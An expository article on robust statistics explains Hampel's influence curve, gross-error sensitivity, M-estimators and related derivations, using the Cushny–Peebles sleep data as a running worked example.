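# The influence curve, gross-error sensitivity and bounded-influence estimation

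## Why a few bad observations matter, and how robust statistics began

Robust statistics studies estimates that change little when the data depart slightly from the assumed model. Classical methods, such as the average and the least-squares line, are optimal if the errors follow a normal distribution exactly. Real errors never quite do, and one misrecorded number can then change the result greatly. The influence curve, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 doctoral thesis, measures this effect. For each possible value x, it gives the rate at which an estimate shifts when a vanishing fraction of the data moves to x. The curve's largest absolute value is the gross-error sensitivity, and bounded-influence estimation uses estimators for which this number is finite. Statisticians first developed these ideas for the centre of a single batch of numbers, then extended them to regression. More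 recently, researchers have applied them to training machine-learning models.

### Ten differences in sleep

In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published measurements of how much longer patients slept with each of two sleep-inducing drugs. For ten patients, the differences between the two gains, in hours, were 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 (for two patients), 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6.

"Student" (William Gosset) used these data in 1908 as the first illustration of his t-test, R. A. Fisher repeated them in his textbook, and many later books copied them as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, computed eleven estimates of the centre of the ten numbers, each with a 95% confidence interval where a method for one existed.

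| Estimate | How it works | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages all ten values | 1.58 | 0.70 to 2.46 |
| 10% trimmed mean | drops one value at each end, averages the rest | 1.40 | 0.85 to 1.95 |
| P15 (a Huber estimator) | caps the pull of distant values | 1.38 | |
| Trimean | weights quartile, median, quartile as 1:2:1 | 1.35 | |
| 20% trimmed mean | drops two values at each end | 1.33 | 0.87 to 1.79 |
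| Hodges–Lehmann | median of the averages of all pairs | 1.32 | |
| Median | middle of the ordered sample | 1.30 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| 25A | lets the pull of a value fade to zero with distance | 1.29 | |
| Skipped mean | mean without 0.0, 2.4 and 4.6 | 1.26 | |
| Skipped trimean | trimean without the same three values | 1.25 | |
| Mean after rejection | mean without 4.6 | 1.24 | |

Ten of the eleven estimates lie between 1.24 and 1.40, although they work in very different ways. The mean is higher, at 1.58, because of one patient's value of 4.6; without it, the mean drops by 0.34. Several of the other estimates, including the 10% trimmed mean and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, stay close to the mean when a sample is normal, so their distance from it here suggests that this sample is not normal.

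The interval for the 20% trimmed mean is only about half as long as the t-interval around the mean. Even the median's interval, which comes from the sign test and which statisticians often avoid as inefficient, is slightly narrower than the mean's at both ends. The choice of method hardly matters for testing whether the two drugs differ, since the t-test gives a significance level of 0.3% and the sign test 0.4%. It does matter for estimating the size of the difference, which is 1.3 hours by the robust estimates and 1.6 by the mean. Hampel pointed out that the t-test's reputation for robustness concerns its false-positive rate, holds only for moderately long tails, and does not extend to the test's power or the length of its intervals.

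Nobody knows whether the 4.6 is a mistake. It may record a patient who responded unusually strongly to one of the drugs, and someone who wants the average gain over all patients, including exceptional ones, has no good reason to discount it. Hampel accepted that robust methods do not apply when the population itself varies widely and the goal is to estimate its expected value, as with incomes. He thought such cases were much rarer than people suppose. For the sleep data, he set aside the medical background and asked only where most of the ten values lie.

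### How often data are wrong, and how little it takes

Data depart from a model for several reasons. Observers round and group their readings, the model may be only an approximation, and some values are gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, a copying mistake or a reading from a member of the wrong population.

Hampel collected practitioners' reports of how common gross errors are. Paul Olmstead put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%. Cuthbert Daniel, writing about industrial data, considered anything from under 1% up to 10% or 20% usual, and mentioned as a rarity one set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8–12%. In seismogram readings by different stations, Freedman could identify 5% as certain errors and another 2% as suspect. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values seem to be the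 rule. This range gives only an order of magnitude, because it rests on only a handful of experience reports and spot checks from the 1960s and early 1970s.

Efficiency measures how well an estimator uses its data, so it can show how much such errors harm an estimate. It is the smallest attainable asymptotic variance divided by the estimator's own. For exactly normal data, the mean has an efficiency of 100% and the median 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 157 observations is about as precise as the mean of 100.

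John Tukey, the Princeton statistician, showed in a survey paper of 1960 how fast the advantage disappears. He supposed that a fraction 1−ε of the data comes from the standard normal distribution Φ and a fraction ε from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the spread:

F(x) = (1−ε) Φ(x) + ε Φ(x/3).

This contamination is mild, since about two thirds of the contaminating values fall within three standard deviations of the centre, where they would not look unusual. But at ε = 0.1 the variance of a single observation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the mean's efficiency has fallen to about 70%. The asymptotic variances of the mean and the median agree to two decimals at that point, so it is fairer to call the two equal than to call the mean worse, as Hampel did. A mean that trims 6% of the sample, by contrast, keeps an efficiency above roughly 95% from ε = 0 to ε = 0.1.

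Measures of spread are even more fragile. The astronomer Arthur Eddington preferred the mean deviation (the average absolute distance from the centre) to the standard deviation, and Fisher replied in 1920 that the mean deviation is only 88% efficient for strictly normal data. Fisher's theorem is correct, but in Tukey's mixture the mean deviation becomes the more efficient of the two once ε reaches 0.0018 (Peter Huber's corrected figure), which is fewer than two observations in a thousand. Hampel took the example as a warning about applying optimality theorems outside mathematics.

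Removing gross errors before analysis helps less than it should, because good data have long tails too. Samples of several thousand observations from astronomy and geodesy, which should be among the best examples of normally distributed data, depart slightly but definitely from the normal distribution. Harold Jeffreys studied nine long series and concluded that careful measurements made under uniform conditions resemble t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. Hampel calculated from Fisher's formulas that, under those distributions, the mean is 80% to 93% efficient and the standard deviation 40% to 83%, while the people using them believe both are 100% efficient.

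### The basic concepts

Most textbooks write an estimator as a formula in n observations. The effect of changing a small part of a distribution is easier to study if we write the estimator as a function T(F) of the whole distribution F, called a statistical functional. The mean is T(F) = ∫ x dF(x), and the median is T(F) = F⁻¹(1/2). The estimate from a sample is T(Fₙ), where Fₙ puts a mass of 1/n on each observation. For the sleep data, Fₙ has mass 0.1 at 4.6 and mass 0.2 at 1.3, because two patients share that value. The mean is 1.58 and the median is 1.30.

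A functional T is Fisher consistent if it returns the true parameter whenever the model holds exactly, so that T(F_θ) = θ for every θ. The mean and the median both satisfy this for a normal distribution centred at θ. For an exponential distribution with mean θ, the median equals 0.693θ, so it must be divided by 0.693 to be Fisher consistent. The requirement determines what a robust estimator estimates, which is a quantity that equals the parameter if the model is true and should change only slightly if the model is slightly wrong.

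The Gauss–Markov theorem, often cited in defence of the mean, shows that least squares is optimal even without normality, but only among linear unbiased estimators, and every robust estimate in the table is nonlinear. More important, as Hampel argued, citing the theorem presupposes that one wants the expected value of the observations "however wrong they be".

The standard robust measure of spread is the median absolute deviation from the median, or MAD:

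MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

In the sleep data the distances from the median of 1.3 are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.3, so the MAD is their median, 0.4. For a normal distribution the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, so Fisher consistency requires dividing by 0.6745, which gives 0.59 hours. The ordinary standard deviation is 1.23 hours, about twice as much, again because of the one large value. That value, 4.6, is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is not especially unusual, but it is 5.6 rescaled MADs from the median.

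An M-estimator of location is the value T that minimises a sum of losses, Σ ρ(xᵢ − T). If ψ is the derivative of ρ, then T also solves

Σ ψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

Squared loss, ρ(t) = t²/2, has ψ(t) = t and gives the mean. Absolute loss, ρ(t) = |t|, has ψ(t) = sign(t) and gives the median. Maximum likelihood is the case ρ = −log f, where f is the assumed density of the errors. Huber's best-known choice is a compromise between the mean and the median. Its ψ(t) equals t when |t| ≤ k, k when t > k, and −k when t < −k.

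For the sleep data, a cap k of 1.5 robust standard deviations is 0.89 hours. The seven middle values enter the equation with their ordinary residuals, while the residual for 0.0 is capped at −0.89 and those for 2.4 and 4.6 are capped at +0.89. The sum is zero at T = 9.69/7 = 1.38. If a clerk had written 46 for 4.6, the mean would rise to 5.72, but the M-estimate would stay at 1.38 because that residual was already capped and the MAD would not change.

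### Two models of bad data

A theory of robustness has to say which bad data it allows. In the Huber contamination model the observations are independent and all follow

(1−ε)F + εH,

where F is the model and H is any distribution whatever. Each observation is good with probability 1−ε and can be anything otherwise. Tukey's mixture is the special case in which H is a wider normal distribution. The number of bad values is a matter of chance: among ten observations with ε = 0.1 there is one on average, but there is none in 35% of samples and there are three or more in 7%.

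In adversarial contamination, an adversary chooses the bad observations instead of chance. The adversary sees the whole clean sample, then replaces a fraction ε of it with any values. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, lists this model among the modern perspectives on the subject, separately from the approaches of Huber and Hampel.

Adversarial contamination is the stronger of the two models. An adversary can imitate Huber's model for any H by replacing randomly chosen observations with draws from H. (Huber's model can by chance produce somewhat more than εn bad values, but the excess is a negligible share of a large sample.) Huber's model can't imitate every adversary, because an adversary can also choose which good observations to remove and fit the replacements to those that remain. The remaining good data are a random sample from F under Huber's model, but may not be under adversarial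 contamination.

An adversary can move the median of a large normal sample further than contamination under Huber's model can. With ε = 0.1, the worst case under Huber's model has all the contamination far out on one side, which moves the median to the point t where 0.9 Φ(t) = 0.5, or 0.14 standard deviations from the centre. An adversary would take a tenth of the sample from the observations below the median and put it far above, which moves the median to the point where Φ(t) = 0.6, or 0.25 standard deviations. The damage is still limited, but it is nearly twice as large. A guarantee that holds against an adversary therefore also holds under Huber's model, but the converse may fail.

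### From informal rejection to a theory

People discarded suspicious observations long before anyone had a theory for it. An anonymous author wrote about trimmed means in 1821, and Peirce in 1852 and Chauvenet in 1863 published formal rules for rejecting outliers. In 1886 the astronomer Simon Newcomb modelled measurement errors as a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads, a form Tukey would later use. Eddington commented on the mean deviation in 1914. Still, the classical models changed little for about a century and a half after Gauss. Gauss had introduced the normal distribution to suit the arithmetic mean, and he knew his main reason was convenience.

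Hampel partly explained how statisticians had managed for so long with estimators as fragile as the mean. Small losses of efficiency went unnoticed because nobody had a better estimate to compare with. People often avoided large losses by switching to the median or transforming the data when these were plainly not normal, by applying a rejection rule, or, probably most often, by simply throwing out the outliers before taking the mean. Any halfway reasonable rule of this kind prevents the worst losses. In 1973 Hampel worried that computers were processing more and more data without a competent statistician looking at them. Some users of least-squares programs had already met the problem. Two of them, Merrill and Schweppe, found no help in the statistics they knew, so they modified their program by intuition and trial and error and arrived at what Hampel considered a remarkably good solution.

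The change began with Tukey's 1960 paper. According to Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how sensitive some classical procedures are to deviations that look negligible, and he quantified that sensitivity. This was the paper's novelty, since the mixture model and the observation that the mean deviation can outperform the standard deviation in practice were not new. Tukey argued that statisticians would notice gross non-normality anyway, so the practical danger lay in departures that are barely detectable or undetectable. Of the statisticians he asked beforehand, only Fisher expected the effects to be large.

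Tukey also narrowed the problem. Stigler (2010) recounts that Tukey declared it enough to study contaminated distributions as alternatives to the normal because, in his judgement, they cover the most important kind of non-normality. This replaced a vague worry about all the ways a model can be wrong with a specific kind of departure that could be written as a formula.

Peter Huber took it up. He had written his thesis in pure mathematics in Zurich, and moved into statistics at the suggestion of two professors there who needed someone to build up the field. In *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch 2008), he recalled arriving at Berkeley as a postdoc in 1961 (Stigler dates the fellowship to 1962–63) and learning much about Tukey from the reprint collection in the department's coffee room. "Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter" (1964) introduced the contamination model with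 a general H and proved that the M-estimator with the capped ψ has the smallest possible worst-case asymptotic variance when H is symmetric. Huber credited Frank Anscombe with the underlying idea that robustness is like insurance, with a small loss of efficiency on good data as the premium.

Hampel (1992), in his *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called Huber's paper the founding work of a stability theory of statistical procedures because it gave the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a model to hold approximately. But Huber told Buja and Künsch that the paper's reliance on large samples had bothered him, because 1% contamination means something different in a sample of 10 than in a sample of 1,000. He thought more highly of his 1965 and 1968 work on robust tests and confidence limits, which reached essentially the same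 estimators for finite samples and without assuming symmetry.

Hampel took a different approach in his thesis, which he wrote at Berkeley under Erich Lehmann and completed in 1968. Huber had fixed an amount of contamination and looked for the best estimator against it. Hampel treated the estimator as a functional T(F) and asked the questions a mathematician would ask about any function.

An estimator, viewed as a function of the distribution, is continuous if its value changes only slightly when the distribution does. Here two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving a small fraction of the mass anywhere and the rest by a small distance, which covers both gross errors and rounding. The mean is not continuous at any distribution. If one thousandth of the mass of a standard normal distribution is moved to the point one million, the mean goes from 0 to about 1,000,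 while the median barely changes. Hampel remarked that mathematical statisticians had been struggling for decades with functionals that are nowhere continuous, apparently without clearly recognising it.

The breakdown point is the fraction of gross errors at which an estimate becomes worthless. It is zero for the mean, α for a mean that trims a fraction α at each end, and one half for the median.

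Continuity guarantees that small changes in the data have small effects, but it doesn't measure how small, and the breakdown point concerns large fractions of bad data. The influence curve measures the effect of small fractions. It is the derivative of T(F), the rate at which T(F) changes as a little mass moves to a point x, so multiplying it by the fraction of bad data at x approximates the error they cause. Hampel considered it the most informative of the three, since one can extrapolate from infinitesimal changes to samples of ordinary size.

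## How to compute an influence curve

Take a distribution F, remove a fraction t of its mass evenly from everywhere, and put that mass at a single point x. The result is the mixture (1−t)F + tΔx, where Δx is the distribution with all its mass at x. The influence curve of a functional T at F is the rate at which T changes as t leaves zero:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (t→0) [T((1−t)F + tΔx) − T(F)] / t.

For each fixed x, this is an ordinary derivative with respect to t. The curve depends on F as well as on T, so the median has different curves for normal and exponential data. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) applied this derivative to trimmed means, maximum-likelihood estimates and M-estimators in general.

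### Von Mises's expansion

Differentiating a statistic is an older idea than robust statistics. Richard von Mises (1947) used it in *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions* to find how a statistic T(Fₙ) varies in large samples. A smooth function g satisfies g(b) ≈ g(a) + g′(a)(b − a) when b is near a. The sample distribution Fₙ is near F when n is large, so by analogy T(Fₙ) should equal T(F), plus the derivative of T in the direction Fₙ − F, plus a small remainder.

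Since Fₙ puts mass 1/n on each observation, Fₙ − F is the average of the n differences between a point mass at Xᵢ and F. If the derivative is linear in the direction, its value for this average is the average of its values for the separate differences. Each of those values is a value of the influence curve, which gives

T(Fₙ) − T(F) = (1/n) Σ IF(Xᵢ; T, F) + remainder.

In a large sample, the error of a complicated statistic behaves like an average of n independent numbers, one for each observation. Van der Vaart's textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* traces the name "influence function" to robust statistics, which is concerned with the individual terms of this average. An observation where the curve is very high can dominate the average.

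### The mean, the variance, the median and M-estimators

Write Fₜ for the mixture (1−t)F + tΔx, μ for the mean of F and σ² for its variance.

The mean of Fₜ is (1−t)μ + tx. Subtracting μ leaves t(x − μ), and dividing by t gives

IF(x; mean) = x − μ.

This holds for every t, so the limit changes nothing. The curve is a straight line and has no upper or lower bound.

The variance of Fₜ has two parts. The original mass contributes (1−t)σ², and the distance between the old mean and the new point contributes t(1−t)(x − μ)². Subtracting σ² and dividing by t leaves (x − μ)² − σ² − t(x − μ)², so in the limit

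IF(x; variance) = (x − μ)² − σ².

Observations within one standard deviation of the mean reduce the variance, and those farther away increase it by an amount that grows with the square of their distance from the mean. For a standard normal distribution, the curve is 24 at x = 5, so moving 1% of the mass there should add about 0.24 to the variance. The exact increase is 0.2375. By the chain rule, the influence curve of the standard deviation is the variance's curve divided by 2σ.

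The median has no explicit formula to differentiate, but it solves an equation. Let m be the median of F, f the density of F, and mₜ the median of Fₜ. Then

(1−t) F(mₜ) + t · 1{x ≤ mₜ} = 1/2,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Now differentiate both sides with respect to t and set t = 0. The factor (1−t) gives −F(m), which is −1/2. The movement of the median gives f(m) times the influence curve, and the added mass gives 1{x ≤ m}. The three terms must sum to zero, so

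IF(x; median) = [1/2 − 1{x ≤ m}] / f(m) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)).

Loh uses the same derivation in *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) but warns that it is not fully rigorous, because the indicator 1{x ≤ mₜ} jumps when mₜ passes x. More careful arguments confirm the result whenever f(m) is positive. For a standard normal distribution, the median's influence curve is −1.25 to the left of the centre and +1.25 to the right, however far away x is. If 10% of the data lie far out on one side, the curve gives an approximate shift in the median of 0.125 standard deviations, while the exact shift is 0.14.

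Other quantiles work the same way. If a fraction p of the mass lies below the quantile q, the influence curve is −(1−p)/f(q) for x below q and p/f(q) for x above. The curve is bounded, but the bound can be large when the density f(q) is low, because few observations then lie near q. For the 95th percentile of a standard normal distribution, the curve equals −0.48 below the percentile and 9.2 above it.

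An M-estimator of location solves E[ψ(X − T(F))] = 0, where E is the average over F. Under the mixture Fₜ, with Tₜ as the new solution, this becomes

(1−t) E[ψ(X − Tₜ)] + t ψ(x − Tₜ) = 0.

Differentiate and set t = 0 again. The factor (1−t) now contributes nothing, because E[ψ(X − T(F))] is zero by definition. The movement of Tₜ contributes −E[ψ′(X − T(F))] times the influence curve, and the added mass contributes ψ(x − T(F)). Hence

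IF(x; T, F) = ψ(x − T(F)) / E[ψ′(X − T(F))].

The denominator doesn't depend on x, so the influence curve has the same shape as ψ, and a bounded ψ gives a bounded curve. With ψ(t) = t, the formula gives the mean's curve. With ψ(t) = sign(t), the derivative ψ′ is zero except at the jump, so E[ψ′] can't be used directly. It is replaced by 2f(m), the rate at which E[sign(X − s)] = 1 − 2F(s) falls as s passes the median m.

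For Huber's ψ with cap k, the denominator is the share of the data within k of the centre. For standard normal data and k = 1.5, this share is 0.866, so the curve has slope 1/0.866 = 1.15 in the middle and levels off at ±1.73. An observation near the centre has about 15% more influence on this estimate than on the mean. This is because the capped observations' ψ values stay constant when the estimate moves slightly, so the estimate has to move further to balance the new observation.

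The calculation so far assumes that the scale is known, but in practice the cap usually depends on an estimate of scale such as the MAD. With an estimated scale S, the equation contains ψ((X − T)/S), and differentiating it adds a term proportional to E[uψ′(u)], where u = (X − T)/S. This expectation is zero for a symmetric distribution and an odd ψ, so the scale estimate then has no first-order effect on the location estimate, though it generally does for skewed data.

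### Mean zero, and the asymptotic variance

The average of the influence curve over F itself is zero. Replacing a fraction t of F with F itself leaves the distribution unchanged, so T doesn't change and its derivative in that direction is zero. Since F is a mixture of point masses, by linearity this derivative is also the average of IF(x; T, F) over x drawn from F. The derived curves have this property because x − μ averages to zero, (x − μ)² averages to σ², and half of the mass lies on each side of the median.

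The expansion therefore writes the estimation error as an average of n independent terms with mean zero. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem applies, and √n (T(Fₙ) − T(F)) approaches a normal distribution with variance

A(T, F) = E[IF(X; T, F)²].

The asymptotic variance of the mean is E[(X − μ)²] = σ². The median's squared influence curve has the same value on both sides of m, so the median's asymptotic variance is that value, 1/(4f(m)²). For normal data f(m) = 1/(σ√(2π)), so this variance is πσ²/2, or about 1.57σ², and the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 64%. For an M-estimator the asymptotic variance is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². Huber's ψ with k = 1.5 gives 0.778/0.751 = 1.04 at the standard normal, an efficiency of 96%.

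In maximum likelihood, ψ is the score, the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter. The influence curve is the score divided by the Fisher information (the mean square of the score), so the asymptotic variance is one over the Fisher information, the smallest attainable. The curve is bounded only if the assumed model has a bounded score. The normal model's score for the mean is linear in x, so its influence curve is unbounded.

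The variance formula also yields standard errors from data. In the usual recipe for a 95% interval, given by Mukhin (2025) in *Kernel von Mises Formula of the Influence Function*, one estimates the curve at each observation, averages the squares, divides by n, and takes 1.96 times the square root on each side of the estimate. For the mean of the sleep data, the interval is 0.86 to 2.30 hours. Hampel's comparison gave no interval for the Huber estimate of 1.38 hours, but the same recipe can be used to compute one. Seven of the ten residuals lie within the cap of 0.89, so E[ψ′] is 0.7. The average of the squared ψ values is 0.309, and the resulting interval is 0.89 to 1.88 hours, about two thirds as long as the one around the mean. Both intervals are probably too short, since ten observations are few for a normal approximation, and the t-interval around the mean is longer.

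Sometimes the first derivative vanishes and the formula gives a variance of zero. The square of the mean, T(F) = μ², has the curve 2μ(x − μ), which is zero everywhere when μ = 0. The next term of the expansion then determines the limiting distribution. The squared sample mean is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, and when multiplied by n it has a scaled chi-squared limit instead of a normal one. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures the squared distance between a sample distribution and a hypothesised one, behaves similarly when the hypothesis is true. Von Mises had already worked out the limits for such cases.

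### When a derivative along one direction misleads

The argument has a gap. The influence curve is a derivative in a fixed direction, towards a point mass at x, as the step t shrinks to zero. The expansion instead uses the direction Fₙ − F, which changes with n. Van der Vaart says this is "not a legal choice" under the definition and assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the remainder is small.

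A derivative along a fixed direction is a Gâteaux derivative, which may exist in every direction and still describe the estimator wrongly. As an artificial example, let T(F) be the mean of F, plus 1 if F has all its mass on finitely many points. If F is normal, the mixture Fₜ contains part of the normal distribution for every t below 1, so the extra 1 never appears and the influence curve is x − μ, the same as for the mean. The derivatives in all other directions also match the mean's. But a sample distribution Fₙ always has all its mass on finitely many points, so the estimate is the sample mean plus 1, and no amount of data removes the error. Breheny notes in lecture slides on nonparametric statistics that Gâteaux differentiability is too weak to ensure that T(Fₙ) approaches T(F).

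A similar problem affects a real estimator, Tukey's "shorth", which is the mean of the shortest interval that holds half of the sample. For a standard normal distribution this interval runs from −0.6745 to 0.6745. A small mass t at a fixed x inside the interval shifts the shorth by 2tx, and one at a fixed x outside has no effect once t is small enough, so the curve is 2x inside and 0 outside. Its mean square is 0.29, which would make the shorth more than three times as precise as the mean, although no well-behaved estimator can beat the mean for normal data. The shorth's error actually shrinks like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). Huber recalls that he and his colleagues first noticed the slow rate in computer output. The calculation fails because a little mass just outside an endpoint can shift the whole interval towards it. For any fixed x this effect disappears as t goes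 to zero, but a real sample always has observations near the endpoints.

Two stronger kinds of derivative close the gap. A Hadamard derivative allows the direction to change as the step shrinks, provided it converges to a limit. This suits sampling, because the scaled difference √n(Fₙ − F) has a limiting distribution. A Fréchet derivative requires more. The error of the linear approximation must be small relative to the distance between F and any nearby distribution, whatever the direction. If we measure distance by the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions, Fₙ is typically about 1/√n from F, so a remainder small relative to that distance is negligible in the central limit theorem. Boos and Serfling (1980), in *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions*, used this distance to turn von Mises's approach into a proof of asymptotic normality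 and applied it to M-estimates.

Fréchet differentiability is often too strong a condition. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, defines it with the same notion of closeness as Hampel's definition of continuity, and shows that a Fréchet-differentiable functional must have a bounded and continuous influence curve. The mean is not Fréchet differentiable in this sense because its curve is unbounded, and the median is not because its curve jumps. Yet both are asymptotically normal with the variance that the formula gives, and the expansion for the mean has no remainder.

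Hadamard differentiability is the practical compromise. *M-estimators and the von Mises method* explains that it is strong enough to carry the central limit theorem over from Fₙ to the estimate, and that more functionals satisfy it. It also obeys a chain rule, so one can break the proof for a complicated estimator into simpler steps. Van der Vaart credits its first systematic use in statistics to an unpublished thesis by J. Reeds, which dealt mainly with robust functionals. A formal calculation with point masses is still the sensible way to start, because it suggests an answer that one can then prove by other means.

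### Influence in an actual sample

With data in hand, one can skip the limit and simply add an observation. Tukey's sensitivity curve starts from n−1 observations, adds an nth at x, and multiplies the change in the estimate by n:

SC(x) = n [Tₙ(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, x) − Tₙ₋₁(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

This is the ratio in the definition of the influence curve, with the distribution of the n−1 observations in place of F and t = 1/n. According to Huber, Tukey proposed it around 1970 and described it in a mimeographed draft of *Exploratory Data Analysis*, but left it out of the printed book. It suited Tukey, who preferred to study the data at hand rather than a hypothetical population.

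For the sleep data, we leave out the patient with 4.6 hours and add a tenth value to the other nine. We keep the cap at 0.89 hours for the Huber estimate below, divide by the number of observations to compute the variance, and do not rescale the MAD.

| Estimate | Nine values | With 4.6 added | SC(4.6) | SC(46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.24 | 1.58 | 3.36 | 44.76 |
| Huber estimate | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
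| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.39 | 1.36 | 9.75 | 1,802 |
| MAD | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean's sensitivity curve is x minus the mean of the other nine values, which here is 4.6 − 1.24 = 3.36. The median's value of zero is partly luck, because the fifth and sixth of the nine ordered values are both 1.3, so any new value of 1.3 or more leaves the median unchanged. If the sixth had been 1.4, the median would have risen to 1.35 and the sensitivity would have been 0.5. A new value of 1.2 or less gives −0.5. The median's curve for these data is therefore asymmetric, but it is bounded on both sides.

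The jackknife leaves out observations that are already in the sample. Maurice Quenouille had proposed the method in 1956 to reduce bias, and Tukey saw in 1958 that it could also measure influence and variability. The pseudovalue of observation i is

Tᵢ* = nTₙ − (n−1)Tₙ₋₁ (computed without xᵢ).

For the mean, the pseudovalue is the observation itself. For example, the pseudovalue for the patient with 4.6 hours is 10 × 1.58 − 9 × 1.244 = 4.6. In general, the pseudovalue minus the estimate approximates the influence curve at xᵢ. Dividing the variance of the pseudovalues by n therefore usually gives a good estimate of the variance of Tₙ. For the mean, the square root of this estimate is the textbook standard error.

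The jackknife fails for the median. If n is even, removing an observation from the lower half makes the upper of the two middle values the new median, and removing one from the upper half makes the lower one the median. The n pseudovalues therefore take at most two values, and their spread depends entirely on the gap between the two middle observations. In the sleep data both middle observations are 1.3, so the jackknife gives the median a standard error of zero, even though the sign-test interval for the median is wide.

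A larger sample doesn't help. The gap between the middle values shrinks like 1/n, but n times the gap stays random. In the limit, the jackknife variance is the correct variance multiplied by the square of an exponential random variable with mean 1. On average it is twice the correct value, but in half of all samples it is less than half the correct value.

Park (2025), in *What we talk about when we talk about influence functions*, derives the leave-one-out influence of a quantile by expanding F around it and then substituting the sample distribution for F, which Park admits is hand-waving. The substitution is unreliable because leaving out one observation changes the distribution by only about 1/n. At that scale, the random irregularities of the sample distribution are as large as the change itself, so its local slope is a poor estimate of the density f(m).

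The median's sensitivity curve has the same randomness. A new observation far to the right moves the median by about half the gap between neighboring observations at the center of the sample, so the curve does not settle at 1/(2f(m)) in a single large sample, though its average over many samples does. *Asymptotic expected sensitivity function and its applications to measures of monotone association* (Zhang, 2024) bases an alternative influence function on expected sensitivity. This function is often equivalent to the Gâteaux version and easier to handle mathematically. Huber notes that, for standard errors, the jackknife has become less popular relative to the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many samples drawn with replacement from the data.

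## Reading the curve: gross-error sensitivity, local-shift sensitivity and rejection point

An influence curve is a function, so it is easier to compare two estimators using a few numbers that summarize each curve. Hampel defined three main numbers, each for a different fault in data.

The gross-error sensitivity is the greatest height of the curve, ignoring sign:

γ*(T, F) = sup over x of |IF(x; T, F)|.

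The gross-error sensitivity, γ*, measures the worst effect a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, can have on an estimator, wherever the wrong value falls. Statisticians call an estimator with a finite γ* B-robust, where B stands for bias.

The local-shift sensitivity is the steepest slope between any two points of the curve:

λ*(T, F) = sup over x ≠ y of |IF(y; T, F) − IF(x; T, F)| / |y − x|.

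Moving one of n observations from x to y changes the estimate by about [IF(y) − IF(x)]/n. So λ* measures the effect of rounding, grouping and other small inaccuracies, per unit of distance moved.

The rejection point is the distance from the centre beyond which an observation has no influence at all. For a distribution centred at zero,

ρ*(T, F) = inf {r > 0 : IF(x; T, F) = 0 whenever |x| > r},

and ρ* is infinite if no such r exists. It concerns clear outliers. The estimator 25A, one of the eleven that Hampel applied to the sleep data, has its rejection point at 9.5 MADs, which is 3.8 hours for those data. A reading of 46 hours would have no pull on it, while the actual 4.6, about 3.3 hours from the centre, keeps a little.

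In his 1973 survey, Hampel listed the ways to make a maximum-likelihood estimator robust, in decreasing order of importance: a bound on γ*, a bound on λ*, and a finite rejection point. Under these side conditions, the estimator should still be Fisher consistent and as efficient as possible at the model. It is a little surprising that he ranked local shifts second, because he wrote in the same survey that rounding is usually the least harmful fault in data.

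The change-of-variance sensitivity, fourth on Hampel's list, concerns the estimate's precision instead of its bias. It is the largest relative rate at which the asymptotic variance grows when a little symmetric contamination is added. For normal data, 1% of such contamination raises the median's variance by at most about 2% and that of a Huber estimator with k = 1.345 by about 3.5%, while the mean's variance can grow without limit. The measure matters most for a ψ-function that returns to zero, because a steep descent inflates the variance. The steepest descent allowed by a given bound on this sensitivity follows a hyperbolic tangent. The change-of-bias sensitivity, last on the list, limits more strictly how steeply ψ may fall.

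### Four estimators at the normal distribution

The table gives the three numbers and the efficiency for a standard normal distribution. The Huber estimator uses k = 1.345, which makes it 95% efficient, with the scale taken as known.

| Estimator | γ* | λ* | ρ* | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | infinite | 100% |
| Median | 1.253 | infinite | infinite | 64% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.602 | 1.25 | infinite | 94% |
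| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.637 | 1.22 | infinite | 95% |

The Huber values follow from the formula for M-estimators. About 82.1% of a standard normal distribution lies within 1.345 of the centre, so the curve has slope 1/0.821 = 1.22 in that range and levels off at 1.345/0.821 = 1.637. The trimmed mean's curve has nearly the same shape. It has slope 1/0.8 = 1.25 up to the 90th percentile, at 1.282, and stays at 1.282/0.8 = 1.602 beyond that.

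The mean and the median are at opposite extremes, and Fisher consistency explains why. If a standard normal distribution shifts by a small δ, its density at x changes from φ(x) to about φ(x)(1 + δx). A Fisher-consistent estimate must move by δ too. By von Mises's expansion it moves by δ E[X · IF(X)], so

E[X · IF(X)] = 1.

The curve's absolute value never exceeds γ*, so 1 ≤ γ* E|X| = 0.798 γ*, and γ* is at least 1.253. The median attains this minimum, so it is the safest of these estimators against a small share of gross errors.

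Integrating the same identity by parts shows that the average slope of the curve is 1, if a jump counts as its height times the density at that point. So λ* is at least 1, and the mean attains that minimum. An estimator whose curve is flat in the tails must have a slope above 1 elsewhere. The Huber estimator has slope 1.22 over 82% of the distribution and slope 0 over the rest, which averages to 1. The median has slope 0 everywhere except at the centre, where its curve jumps by 2.51.

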